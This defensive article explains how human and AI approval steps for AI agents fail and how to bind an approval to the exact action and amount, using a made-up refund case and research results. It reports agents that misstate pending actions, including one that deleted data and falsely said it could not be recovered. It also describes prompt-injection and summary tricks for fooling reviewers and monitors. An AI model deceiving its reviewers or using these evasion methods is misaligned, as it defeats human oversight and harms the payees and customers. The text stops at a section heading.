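# Approval manipulation in AI workflows: binding a human approval to a specific action and amount

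## What an approval step does and where it can fail

An approval step pauses an automated process so that an action proposed by software goes ahead only if a person approves it. Approval steps have become a standard safeguard for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to propose or carry out actions such as issuing refunds, editing customer records and sending email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight when an agent cancels orders, authorizes large refunds or makes payments, at least until confidence in the agent has grown.

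Pausing for approval offers protection only if the action that follows is the one the person approved. Several pieces of software handle the request between the click and the payment, and a fault in any of them can make the payment differ from what the person approved.

### How common approval steps are

Most agent products on the market have some form of approval step. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted 15 of 21 production agent systems (71%) that pause for a user to approve or reject an operation, as of April 2026. They give the figure of 15 in the abstract, appendix and summary tables, but their itemised table of approval mechanisms seems to name only 13 production systems, which would still be a clear majority (62%).

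The 71% figure covers only widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms, which Wang and colleagues catalogued from official documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Most of the approvals they found concern single commands or calls, such as shell commands in Claude Code and calls to outside services in ChatGPT Actions. They also found that ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus ask the user to allow an action without giving any context. The 71% counts all systems that ask for approval, regardless of how much their prompts tell the user.

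Users do notice these requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 107 of 115 respondents either had seen an agent ask for permission or were unsure whether they had; the other eight had not. Some organisations go further and leave the action itself to people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes a team whose agent recommends fixes for system incidents while engineers carry them out. (The same study's figure of 74% for human involvement concerns people who check outputs for correctness, a much wider practice than approving an action before it runs.)

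### One refund in five stages

Take an invented case. A customer asks for money back, and an agent at the company's service desk proposes a refund under these rules:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Case | C-1042, at resource version 7 |
| Operation and amount | Refund of EUR 184.00 |
| Payee | The card used for original payment P-77 |
| When approval is needed | From EUR 100 upwards |
| Reviewer's limit | EUR 500 |
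| Life of an approval | Ten minutes |

The resource version is a number that changes whenever anyone alters the case. If a colleague adds a note or issues a credit, C-1042 moves from version 7 to version 8.

**The agent proposes an action.** After reading the customer's messages and the payment history, it submits a request. The request has a structured part containing the case, operation, amount, currency, payee and other fields that matter. Once the system has fixed those values, they form the action record. The agent usually adds a model-written summary, which explains the proposed action and the reasons for it in ordinary language. A refund of EUR 80.00 would go through without approval, but this one is above EUR 100, so the system holds it.

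The approval screen is everything the system shows the reviewer when asking for a decision. Its contents may come from the action record, the agent's summary or both, and the reviewer often cannot tell which.

**The reviewer decides.** The amount is within the EUR 500 limit, so this reviewer is authorized to approve it. A refusal has to be just as effective as an approval.

**The system records the decision**, including who made it and when. A well-designed system also records exactly which action the decision covers. The ten minutes begin, and the system issues an approval token, the data that will later prove that the reviewer approved a given action record.

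**The execution service performs the refund.** This software runs outside the agent. It checks the approval before performing the refund and is the last place where the payment can be stopped.

The last two stages use three technical terms. A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. According to the *message digest* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest. A refund of EUR 184.00 therefore has a completely different digest from the same refund at EUR 1,840.00. But anyone who has the data can compute its digest, so a digest alone identifies an action but doesn't show who approved it.

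A *digital signature* links data to a person or a system. In NIST's *digital signature* entry, the holder of a private key signs the data, and others verify the signature with the matching public key. A successful check shows which key was used to sign and that the data has not changed since. The signature does not keep the data secret.

A *token* is a piece of data that a program presents to obtain something, much as a person presents a cloakroom ticket to collect a coat. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. If an approval token records only that someone approved, whoever holds it can try to use it for a different action. *Binding* addresses this by tying the approval to one action record, so that it is invalid for any other. Commonly, the token contains the digest of the approved record, and the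 execution service compares it with the digest of the action it is about to perform.

### Three places where the approval comes apart

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) identify three places where an approval can fail: what the human sees, what the human's device signs, and what the system then executes. The second also applies to systems without signatures, where the weak point is whatever record represents the decision. A single change to the refund is enough to cause each failure.

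*The screen hides a changed payee.* The action record names a card unrelated to payment P-77, but the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, which describes a refund of EUR 184.00 to the customer's original card. The reviewer approves it. The system can then compute the right digest, the token can be valid, and the execution service can find that the record and approval match, yet the money still goes to the wrong card because the approval is bound to an action the reviewer never saw. Reading the summary carefully doesn't prevent this. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, language models acting as reviewers mostly let such summaries pass.

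*A "yes" for C-1042 is used on C-1043.* This time the screen is accurate and the reviewer approves the right refund, but the system records the approval against the agent's session without the case number. The agent then submits the approval with a request on C-1043, another customer's case. If that refund is also for EUR 184.00, a check on the amount won't catch the error. An approval that identifies only a run, a tool or a session can be reused this way because nothing in it distinguishes one request from another.

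*EUR 1,840.00 is paid where EUR 184.00 was approved.* The approval screen and the approval record are both correct. The execution service confirms that a valid approval exists for C-1042, but then takes the amount from the agent's latest message. EUR 1,840.00 is also far above this reviewer's approval limit. A service that checks only whether an approval exists misses both faults. European payment law already ties the payer's authentication code to the amount and payee to prevent this kind of mismatch.

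A workflow can also carry out an action after a person has rejected it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes, with the outside services intercepted. They could compare an approval with a rejection on equal terms in 59 of the workflows, and four of those carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the answer. One of them sent the customer a response, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the record. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, from 2.7% to 16.2%, and public templates may be rougher than the workflows companies run internally. All four workflows contained an approval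 gate, so an inspection that only looked for one would have passed them.

An approval step can also fail because an approved action is never completed. If the customer on C-1042 never receives an approved refund, that is a failure even without a theft. Deng and colleagues gave three language models 300 approved retail tasks, and the models left seven unfinished. They took no forbidden action in the 300 matching tasks where approval was rejected. In some of the seven, the model asked for further confirmation, which can be justified when a price has changed.

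### Attack, error and innocent change

The wrong payee, case or amount can have quite different origins, and it helps to keep them apart.

An approval step can fail because of *prompt injection*. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes this as untrusted text or data entering an AI system with malicious contents intended to override the system's instructions. An agent that handles refunds reads such text in emails, attachments and case notes. A customer's attachment may tell the agent to send the refund to another card and describe it as the original one. OpenAI's guide to building agents illustrates its safety checks with a more direct example, a user message that orders the agent to forget its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. An instruction planted in an attachment is worse for an approval step because the attacker can influence both the action and the explanation that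 accompanies it. Screening incoming text reduces the risk, but the approval step must still work when screening fails.

An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. It may confuse two open cases or misplace a decimal point. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records from an investor's database, made up about 4,000 users and falsely told him that the data could not be recovered. The false report matters as much as the deletion, because a reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its own work has no protection when that account is also wrong. Huang argues more broadly that a series of individually approved operations can add up to an outcome that nobody authorized. Binding does not prevent this, since it secures each approval separately.

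A record can also change while the request waits, without anyone lying or making a mistake. Suppose the reviewer approves the refund at version 7 of the case, and a colleague then refunds the EUR 184.00 by hand, which moves the case to version 8. The agent's proposal was right when it was made, but carrying it out now would pay the customer twice. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as the interval between reading a state in one step and acting on it in the next, during which an adversary or external process may alter that state.

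Deng and colleagues reproduced a version of this failure with banking tools in Agno, a framework for building agents. The approval allowed a transfer only if a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the transfer ran, another authorized payment settled and left too little money to make the transfer and keep the reserve. The transfer still went through in all four approved runs with each of three models, although the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of them. A ten-minute limit on approvals shortens the interval in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it, because a colleague can change a case in a few seconds.

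The causes call for partly different remedies. A better model may make fewer mistakes and follow planted instructions less often, but it cannot stop a colleague from editing C-1042. The execution service needs to detect when the payee differs from the approved one and reject the payment, whatever the cause.

### Why proving who clicked does not prove what was approved

A common way to strengthen approvals is to check the reviewer's identity more strictly, with a passkey, a one-time code or a face scan. A stronger identity check would have helped in a red-team exercise that Kodathala and colleagues cite. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner, confirmed it.

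AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, asks teams to log approval decisions with timestamps and reviewer identities. Such a log would have changed nothing in the three refund failures. The right reviewer clicked each time, within the EUR 500 limit, and every log entry would have been accurate. An audit needs both the timestamp and the reviewer's identity, but they cannot distinguish a refund of EUR 184.00 from one of EUR 1,840.00.

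*An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, an opinion piece by the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, describes a hypothetical purchase of machinery. An employee sees a supplier, a quantity and a maximum price, verifies her identity and approves. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping destination. The biometric check would still match her face, but the transaction is no longer the one she approved. Tsipursky argues that what the person saw, which action she authorized and when that authorization lapsed are separate records from the identity check, and that a single green tick merges them. The article contains no measurements, but the distinction does not depend on any.

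One-time codes have the same weakness. A code sent to the reviewer's phone shows that someone with access to the phone took part, and it can be passed along to approve any request that accepts it. A digital signature is better only if it covers the right data. Signing a random login challenge proves that the reviewer's device was used, but the signature also fixes the case, the amount and the payee if the challenge incorporates the digest of the action record. Even then, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, a passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the reviewer knows only what the page shows.

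## How a model-written summary misleads a reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the agent's account of an action can judge only that account. If the action record for case C-1042 names the wrong card, the agent could describe the request in either of these ways:

| Summary | Text on the approval screen |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Refund EUR 184.00 on case C-1042. The money goes to a different card from the one behind payment P-77. |
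| Misleading | Refund EUR 184.00 on case C-1042. The customer has returned the goods, and the amount matches payment P-77. |

The misleading version of the summary contains only true statements, but it leaves out the payee. A careful reviewer could check the case, the amount and the returned goods, find nothing wrong, and still send the money to a stranger.

### How summaries and actions come apart

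A summary can mislead a reviewer by omitting a single field. Kodathala and colleagues built a test case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent writes the email but adds a blind copy to an outside address, and its description omits only that copy. The researchers showed the approval request to 15 language models acting as reviewers. All of them approved it based on the description, and one reasoned that the action matched the user's request exactly. They all refused it once they could see the full list of recipients.

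A summary can also get every field right but omit a fact that makes the action wrong, such as a refund that a colleague has already made by hand. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with invoices. A user lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Even an exact display of the pending action would not reveal the problem, because the raw rows went into the file several steps earlier.

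Agents usually also give reasons for an action, and these can persuade a reviewer when the facts would not. "The customer has waited nine days and a supervisor has agreed" doesn't describe an action, and the reviewer can't check the supervisor's agreement from the screen. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 poster by Za and colleagues, who found that agents' justifications made AI monitors more likely to approve actions that broke policy.

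Vague labels are harder to notice. "Resolve case C-1042" could mean issuing a refund, issuing a credit note or closing the case without payment, so a reviewer who approves it has not chosen among them.

The agent can also make a mistake, such as writing EUR 184.00 in the summary while submitting EUR 1,840.00. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food from a restaurant. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

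A summary always omits some details, and the harm depends on which ones. An attacker who controls the agent can choose what it leaves out, and practitioners have reported deployed agents that misstated a pending action to the person approving it.

### What fifteen language models let through

Some products already send approval requests to a second AI model instead of a person, so it matters how well models review them. The fullest test so far comes from Kodathala and colleagues, who gave 34 requests to each of 15 recent models from nine vendors, together with the task the user had originally typed. They had manipulated 23 of the requests, with changes such as a swapped payee, an extra recipient, a look-alike web address, or harmful text pushed out of view. The other 11 were harmless but looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment that the user had asked for.

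Each model saw every request in three forms:

- the agent's description alone
- an approval screen built from the action itself, with the agent's description in a box marked as untrusted
- the same screen without the box

The models judged each form four times, once at the setting where their answers vary least and three times with more randomness, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

The models refused 30% of the manipulated requests (95% interval 27% to 32%) when judging from the agent's description, and 98% (97% to 99%) when judging from the screen with the box. Every model improved. The weakest went from 13% to 90%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best on descriptions alone, went from 52% to 100%.

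The 30% is an average over very different tricks. When the agent added a recipient, described a different action from the real one or hid part of the content, the models working from the description caught nothing. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address, which a more careful agent would have left out. The average depends heavily on which tricks the researchers chose, and it could be close to zero against an attacker who controls the wording.

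Some manipulated requests had descriptions identical, character for character, to those of harmless requests. No reviewer who sees only the description can tell such requests apart, so training reviewers or buying a better model does not help in these cases.

Detection was also imperfect with the screen built from the action. The lowest detection rate was 88%, for changes in plain view such as two transposed digits in an account number. Some models accepted a wrong value because it looked plausible.

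The better screen, the one with the box, also led models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, with individual models ranging from 0% to 39%. They refused none when working from descriptions. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real documents, the researchers had filled message bodies with placeholder text, which appeared on the screen but not in the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model cited the placeholder, which was reasonable because the user had asked for a report and the email contained a stand-in for one. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The other 15 all concerned a single request, whose payment note mentioned an earlier credit that the user had not mentioned.

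The same flaw could have inflated the 98% catch rate, but only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of manipulated requests mentioned the placeholder. Counting all 81 as misses would still leave a catch rate of 92%.

### The same rates in a queue of 1,000 requests

Two thirds of the test requests were manipulated, a far higher share than any refund desk would see in practice. The table therefore applies the measured rates to 1,000 requests, 10 of which are manipulated.

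| What the model reviewer sees | Manipulated requests approved, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 990 | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 7 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Screen built from the action, as measured | 0.2 | 158 | about 10 of 168 |
| The same screen, leaving out refusals over placeholders | 0.2 | 20 | about 10 of 30 |

If every request were a refund of EUR 184.00, relying on the description would send EUR 1,288 to the wrong people. The screen would let through one bad refund in about 5,000 requests, but at the measured rate it would also delay 158 refunds that customers were owed. Someone would have to sort through 168 refusals to find the ten correct ones, and a team might soon stop reading them after finding that 94% were false. The work looks manageable if there are only 20 false refusals.

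Both figures for harmless requests are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, since the researchers picked those 11 requests to look odd. A routine refund to the original card should raise fewer objections. On the screen with the box, Gemini 4 Argon refused every manipulated request and none of the harmless ones. This suggests that a reviewer can catch more manipulated requests without refusing more harmless ones, although 11 harmless requests are too few to be sure.

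### A simulated reviewer who believes the agent

The same researchers ran a larger test with simulated reviewers, which are programs that follow fixed rules. Using AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, they replayed 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with a planted instruction. The pairs covered office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while it requested the attacker's action.

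One simulated reviewer compared the approval screen with the user's task. When the screen showed the agent's own account of the action, 54% of attacks succeeded (95% interval 42% to 65%), but when it was generated from the action itself, the rate was 3% (0% to 11%). In the banking tasks, which are the closest to a refund, the rate fell from 67% to zero. The attacks that still succeeded all used actions that the system's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so no approval screen could have stopped them.

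Another simulated reviewer relied on the agent's text whenever the screen showed any. With the better screen, attacks on this reviewer succeeded 54% of the time, the same as before, because that screen still had a box containing the agent's explanation. Removing the box lowered the rate to 5% (1% to 13%).

Both reviewers are unrealistic extremes. The comparing program has the correct action to compare against, and Kodathala and colleagues treat it as an upper limit that no person would reach. The believing program follows rules that make it ignore the correct fields it is shown. Together they show that the screen's benefit depends on whether the reviewer reads the action or the agent's explanation of it. The same team reached the same conclusion in a formal analysis of their approval system using Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. When they dropped the assumption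 that the reviewer decides from the action's own fields, Tamarin found a case in which the agent writes that it is sending 5 to Alice, the action pays 500 to an attacker, and the reviewer's signature on the action is valid.

The 15 language models behaved like the comparing program. Removing the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. The experiments don't show whether people would behave the same way. They come from a single preprint that had no human subjects and disclaims any conclusion about how often people catch these attacks.

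### What people catch

The closest human counterpart is an experiment in which Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers, recruited through social media, to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. Each person used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. With 20 people per screen, each screen was tested on 120 decisions about unsafe requests and 120 about harmless ones.

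| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values in the request | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact values, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

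As in the language-model experiment, reviewers who saw more of the action approved fewer unsafe requests and refused more harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so rearranging may have had no effect.

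People gained much less than the models did, partly because two thirds of the unsafe requests resembled the invoice example, where the fault lay in earlier steps and reviewers could not detect it from the exact values. The other 40 of the 120 unsafe requests on each screen were visibly wrong, for instance because the user had prohibited the recipient. Reviewers with the full log approved 10 of those 40, and reviewers with the rearranged facts approved 7. The language models missed about 2%. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but nothing in the human data suggests that people would catch 98%.

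In the queue of 1,000 requests with 10 manipulated, these rates would mean five or six bad approvals and 82 harmless requests refused with the short description, and two or three bad approvals and 140 harmless requests refused with the best screen. Real reviewers might well do worse, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. They did not preregister their analysis, and they varied how much reviewers saw but not whether the agent lied.

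A larger study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice when an agent deceives them. In it, 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking transport with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks without knowing that the study was about security, then said whether anything had seemed unusual. "Unsure" counted as noticing. When the only warning was a notice at the start, only 8.6% noticed anything, and 2.7% could say correctly what had gone wrong. With a reminder beside every reply, 20.0% noticed something, and with an alert that interrupted the work, 25.0% did.

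These percentages need some care, partly because Li and colleagues report groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. This discrepancy weakens the comparison between the warnings more than the overall finding. Participants were also using an agent to complete a job rather than approving a single payment. Some of the attacks also left little visible evidence. In the hiring task, the planted instruction was in an invisible layer of a candidate's CV, so participants could detect it only through something odd in the agent's ranking. The language models had similarly little evidence when they caught none of the hidden recipients.

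The transport task resembles a refund because the agent manipulated a price, adding ten dollars to a competitor's fare. Only 7.9% of people noticed with the opening notice and 15% with the interrupting alert. In a web search task, the same alert raised detection from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. An alert helps little if finding the answer takes a long search. A warning above the refund on C-1042 would have the same weakness if the reviewer had to open another system to find out which card paid for P-77.

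### Why people accept a wrong account

Participants in these studies tended to check what was easy to check. One participant in *Are You Sure?* reported looking at the first few items and trusting the agent when they matched. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw the same habit in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm, who judged the work of a web-browsing agent. People redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text but missed an error elsewhere. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six runs, it could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. For the refund, the amount is the easy thing to check, so a reviewer who sees the correct EUR 184.00 can miss that the payee is wrong.

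A sensible-looking procedure also persuaded people. In the second of these studies, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linking to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is only suggestive, because each kind of summary came with different tasks and each percentage rests on about two dozen judgements. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, so they had judged the plan and assumed it had been carried out properly. In this respect they were closer than the language models to the simulated reviewer who believes the agent's text.

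The checklist could also repeat the agent's false claims. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own trace to imitate what an automatic system would produce, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed the requirement as met. A structured display looks more trustworthy than prose, but it is no more reliable if its contents come from the same agent.

In the last of the three studies, a redesigned interface built around such a checklist barely changed accuracy. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with it and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But their confidence rose. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they rated their certainty at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 on the older interface.

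Confidence misled people in other settings too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. A refund to the wrong card is like a silent defect because the payment goes through and no error message appears. Li and colleagues found almost no difference between people who said they often checked AI output, who noticed 8.26% of the attacks, and those who said they checked less often, who noticed 8.22%.

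Warnings can add to the false confidence. Some participants in the same study who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected. The box marked "untrusted" on an approval screen could have the same effect, although none of these studies tested this.

Human supervision helps against some kinds of manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined websites designed to steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example through preset options or hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent, and they sometimes avoided a trick without recognising it. Supervision also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. The deception came from the website, so a supervisor could still get an accurate account from the agent.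 A reviewer reading a misleading summary has no such account, unless the approval screen takes the payee and the amount from the action record.

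## Building the approval screen from the action itself

Banks faced the same problem when customers began paying from their own computers. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for signing in, explains in *FIDO Transaction Confirmation* (2020) that malware in the browser can create or alter a payment, and that the customer cannot easily tell the money is going to the wrong person. The remedy is a principle called *what you see is what you sign*, which means that the details a person sees when authorizing something must match the details the authorization covers.

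*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) traces the principle to digital signatures, where attackers could make a document look different from the data being signed. Banks and makers of cryptocurrency wallets built the principle into devices with their own small screens, which get the payment details from a secure chip without going through the customer's computer.

OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, applies the principle to bank transfers. The customer must be able to recognise the target account and the amount, and the bank's server must generate and store the details the customer confirms. If the browser supplies those details, malware can display one payment and send another. European payment rules also require the payer to see the amount and payee at every stage of an online payment.

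### Why the agent must not write the fields

The agent is the untrusted part of an approval step, as the customer's computer is in a bank transfer, and it usually also writes the request. The fields the reviewer uses to decide must therefore come from trusted code, meaning software that the agent cannot alter and that reads the action record and the company's own systems. A screen built this way raised the language models' catch rate from 30% to 98%.

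Copying the agent's request onto the screen is not always enough. Suppose the request contains the field "original card: yes". Trusted code could display that field exactly, and the reviewer would still be reading the agent's claim. To establish that the money is going back to the right card, the code has to look up payment P-77 and compare the card used there with the one receiving the money. If no system can confirm a claim, the screen should show who made it. For example, when the agent states that a user asked for the action, Agent Step-Up (ASU), the approval system built by Kodathala and colleagues, notes on the approval card that the agent asserted this and that nobody verified it.

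Some values in a request only refer to other values. "Refund to the customer's default card" may copy the request exactly without telling the reviewer which card will receive the money. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes a dry run, in which software works out what a request would do and the reviewer approves that result. In a test of 1,377 requests written by language models, 7.8% had unsafe effects beyond what was approved when the approval covered only the tool, the session or the arguments. With the dry run and a second check just before execution, none did.

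### Rules for the screen

Kodathala and colleagues set rules for their approval card, most of them meant to stop tricks that had worked against other designs. The rules apply to refunds with little change.

**The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the action**, and the system checks whether each recipient is new. An agent could add a second payee under a harmless-looking field name, and a screen that reads only the "payee" field would not show it.

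**Each value needs a type and currency.** A payment system may store EUR 184.00 as 18400 cents, so a bare "18400" on the screen could mean EUR 184.00 or EUR 18,400.00. Adding up amounts is also risky. In one attack, the agent sends an amount of 10,000 and a "total" of minus 10,000, so the sum being checked is zero. ASU accepts only one amount and one currency per request.

**Showing invisible characters.** In a test of the card, the agent hid a command that downloads and runs a program behind 3,000 blank Braille characters, which would push it out of view on an ordinary screen. The card replaced the blanks with a marker showing their number. Other invisible characters can reverse the order in which text appears, so the card prints these as visible codes.

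An approval screen should keep field names chosen by the agent separate from trusted labels. Otherwise, an agent could name a field "Verified by client" and make it look like a label from the system. To prevent this, ASU puts all agent-chosen names in a separate section and adds the prefix "arg." to each.

The approval screen should limit how much of a long value it shows, warn the approver that there is more text, and include a button that opens the rest. Otherwise the approver can miss harmful text just past the cutoff.

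**Different actions should look different.** Kodathala and colleagues use an automated test to check that records with different digests never produce the same approval card. A refund screen that identifies a bank card only by its last four digits could easily fail this test, because two bank cards can share those digits. The screen can show them to help the approver recognize the card, but trusted code must compare the full card identifiers and show whether they match.

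### The complete screen for the refund

For the refund on C-1042, the screen could look like this. The card digits are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Refund EUR 184.00 to the card ending 4821 | Action record |
| Case | C-1042, version 7, open | Case system |
| Current state | Payment P-77: EUR 184.00 paid, EUR 0.00 refunded | Payment system |
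| Exact change | Total refunded on P-77 rises from EUR 0.00 to EUR 184.00 | Action record and payment system |
| Payee | Card ending 4821, the same card as payment P-77 | Action record, compared with payment system |
| Amount | EUR 184.00, within your limit of EUR 500 | Action record and approval rules |
| Reversibility | The company cannot recall this refund once it has been sent | Company's rules for refunds |
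| Expiry | Your approval will lapse after ten minutes | Approval rules |
| Agent's explanation | Unverified, closed until you open it | Agent |
| Buttons | Refuse (selected by default); Approve refund of EUR 184.00 | Trusted code |

If the action record named a stranger's card, the payee row would show that the card differs from the one behind P-77, and a warning would appear under the heading. If the agent had asked for EUR 1,840.00, the reviewer would see a refund ten times the size of the payment, and the Approve button would be unavailable because the amount exceeds the EUR 500 limit. If a colleague had already refunded the customer by hand, the exact change would read "from EUR 184.00 to EUR 368.00". The payee and amount alone would give the reviewer no reason to suspect a duplicate.

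The current state matters for other operations too. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The approval lists the students, the opening and closing times and a fingerprint of the questions, along with the conditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished.

The screen also must not change while someone is reading it. ASU never rebuilds a card already on display, so a value cannot change just before the reviewer clicks. If C-1042 moves to version 8 after the card is displayed, the execution service has to catch the change.

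### A short screen or a full one

A more detailed screen takes longer to read, and some devices have little room, so OWASP's guidance varies with the device. A text message can include the account, amount and type of transfer, but a customer who has to type the details into an unconnected card reader should probably enter only the amount and part of the account number.

Kodathala and colleagues compared a short approval screen with a full one by replaying the AgentDojo attacks with an agent that described its actions honestly. Both versions bound the approval to every field, but the short screen showed only the payee and amount. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short screen and 6% with the full one. The short screen left out an email's subject, its text and any extra recipient, so it did not show attacks that changed them.

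The reviewer in this test was a program that skimmed the title, recipients, amounts and warnings. It overlooked differences at rates the researchers chose, such as 20% for a changed name in an email address and 5% for a plainly different website. The test's exact results therefore depend on guesses about human attention. Their direction is more dependable, because no reviewer can notice a field that isn't on the screen.

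More detail also takes more effort to read. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues measured mental workload with a standard questionnaire. The average score was 27.3 with the short description, 31.6 with the exact values, and 44.3 when the screen added the user's instructions and a full log. Exact values seem to add much less effort than a long history. This favours a refund screen that shows all the rows above and links to the customer's correspondence, which few decisions will need. The heading and warnings should come first, because a hurried reviewer may read nothing else.

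### Keeping, collapsing or removing the agent's explanation

These systems differ in whether and how they show the agent's explanation. Weng's design displays it as untrusted text. ASU hides it until the reviewer opens it, and the Verifiable Action Card, a design for browser agents, leaves it out.

The strongest evidence for removing the agent's explanation comes from the simulated reviewer who believed whatever the agent wrote. The better screen helped this reviewer only once the explanation was gone. Removing it hardly affected the 15 language models, although the average share of harmless requests they refused rose from 16% to about 19%. Gemini 4 Argon refused no harmless requests with the explanation and 11% without it. Kodathala and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any model, so these increases are only weak evidence that an explanation helps legitimate requests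 get approved.

A refund reviewer needs to know why the customer is owed money, and the action record doesn't include the reason. The company's own data, such as a warehouse entry confirming that the goods came back, is a better source for it than the AI's explanation. When the screen shows that entry, the explanation adds little and the designer can remove it. If there is no such entry to show, collapsing the explanation is a reasonable compromise, because reviewers can open it to find out what to check, and it can't mislead anyone who never opens it.

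### Rebuilding an action from a web page

A refund made through the company's own software arrives as a structured record, but an agent working in a web browser has only pages, forms and buttons, whose labels an attacker may have written. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen for this setting.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The only button on the page is labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields in the form would transfer 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary confirmation asks whether to approve "Save draft". The Verifiable Action Card instead reads the form itself and extracts the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any file to be uploaded. It appears in the browser's own window frame, where web pages cannot draw, and Deny is the default. The software also compares the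 recipient and amount with the user's typed instruction and warns if the user did not mention one of them. It checks both again as the form is sent.

The researchers tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, in 293 trials across five language models. Without any confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. The ordinary confirmation lowered this to only 72%, while the card lowered it to zero. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation.

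The zero has two limitations. The reviewer was again a program, this time one that refused every action carrying a warning, so the test shows that the software flagged or stopped the attacks, but people might click past the same warnings. Also, two of the five models supplied 248 of the 293 trials.

Irshad and colleagues assume that the attacker controls neither the browser nor the user's instruction. The card also depends on the software recognising a recipient in the form, which it does by looking for field names such as "to", "iban" and "payee", or for a value that looks like an email address. It would miss an account number in a field called "ref7" and leave the recipient blank. Under the published rules, a blank recipient doesn't trigger a warning, although an amount that the user never mentioned still would. The rules have no separate result for a form that the software cannot interpret.

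### When the software cannot tell what an action does

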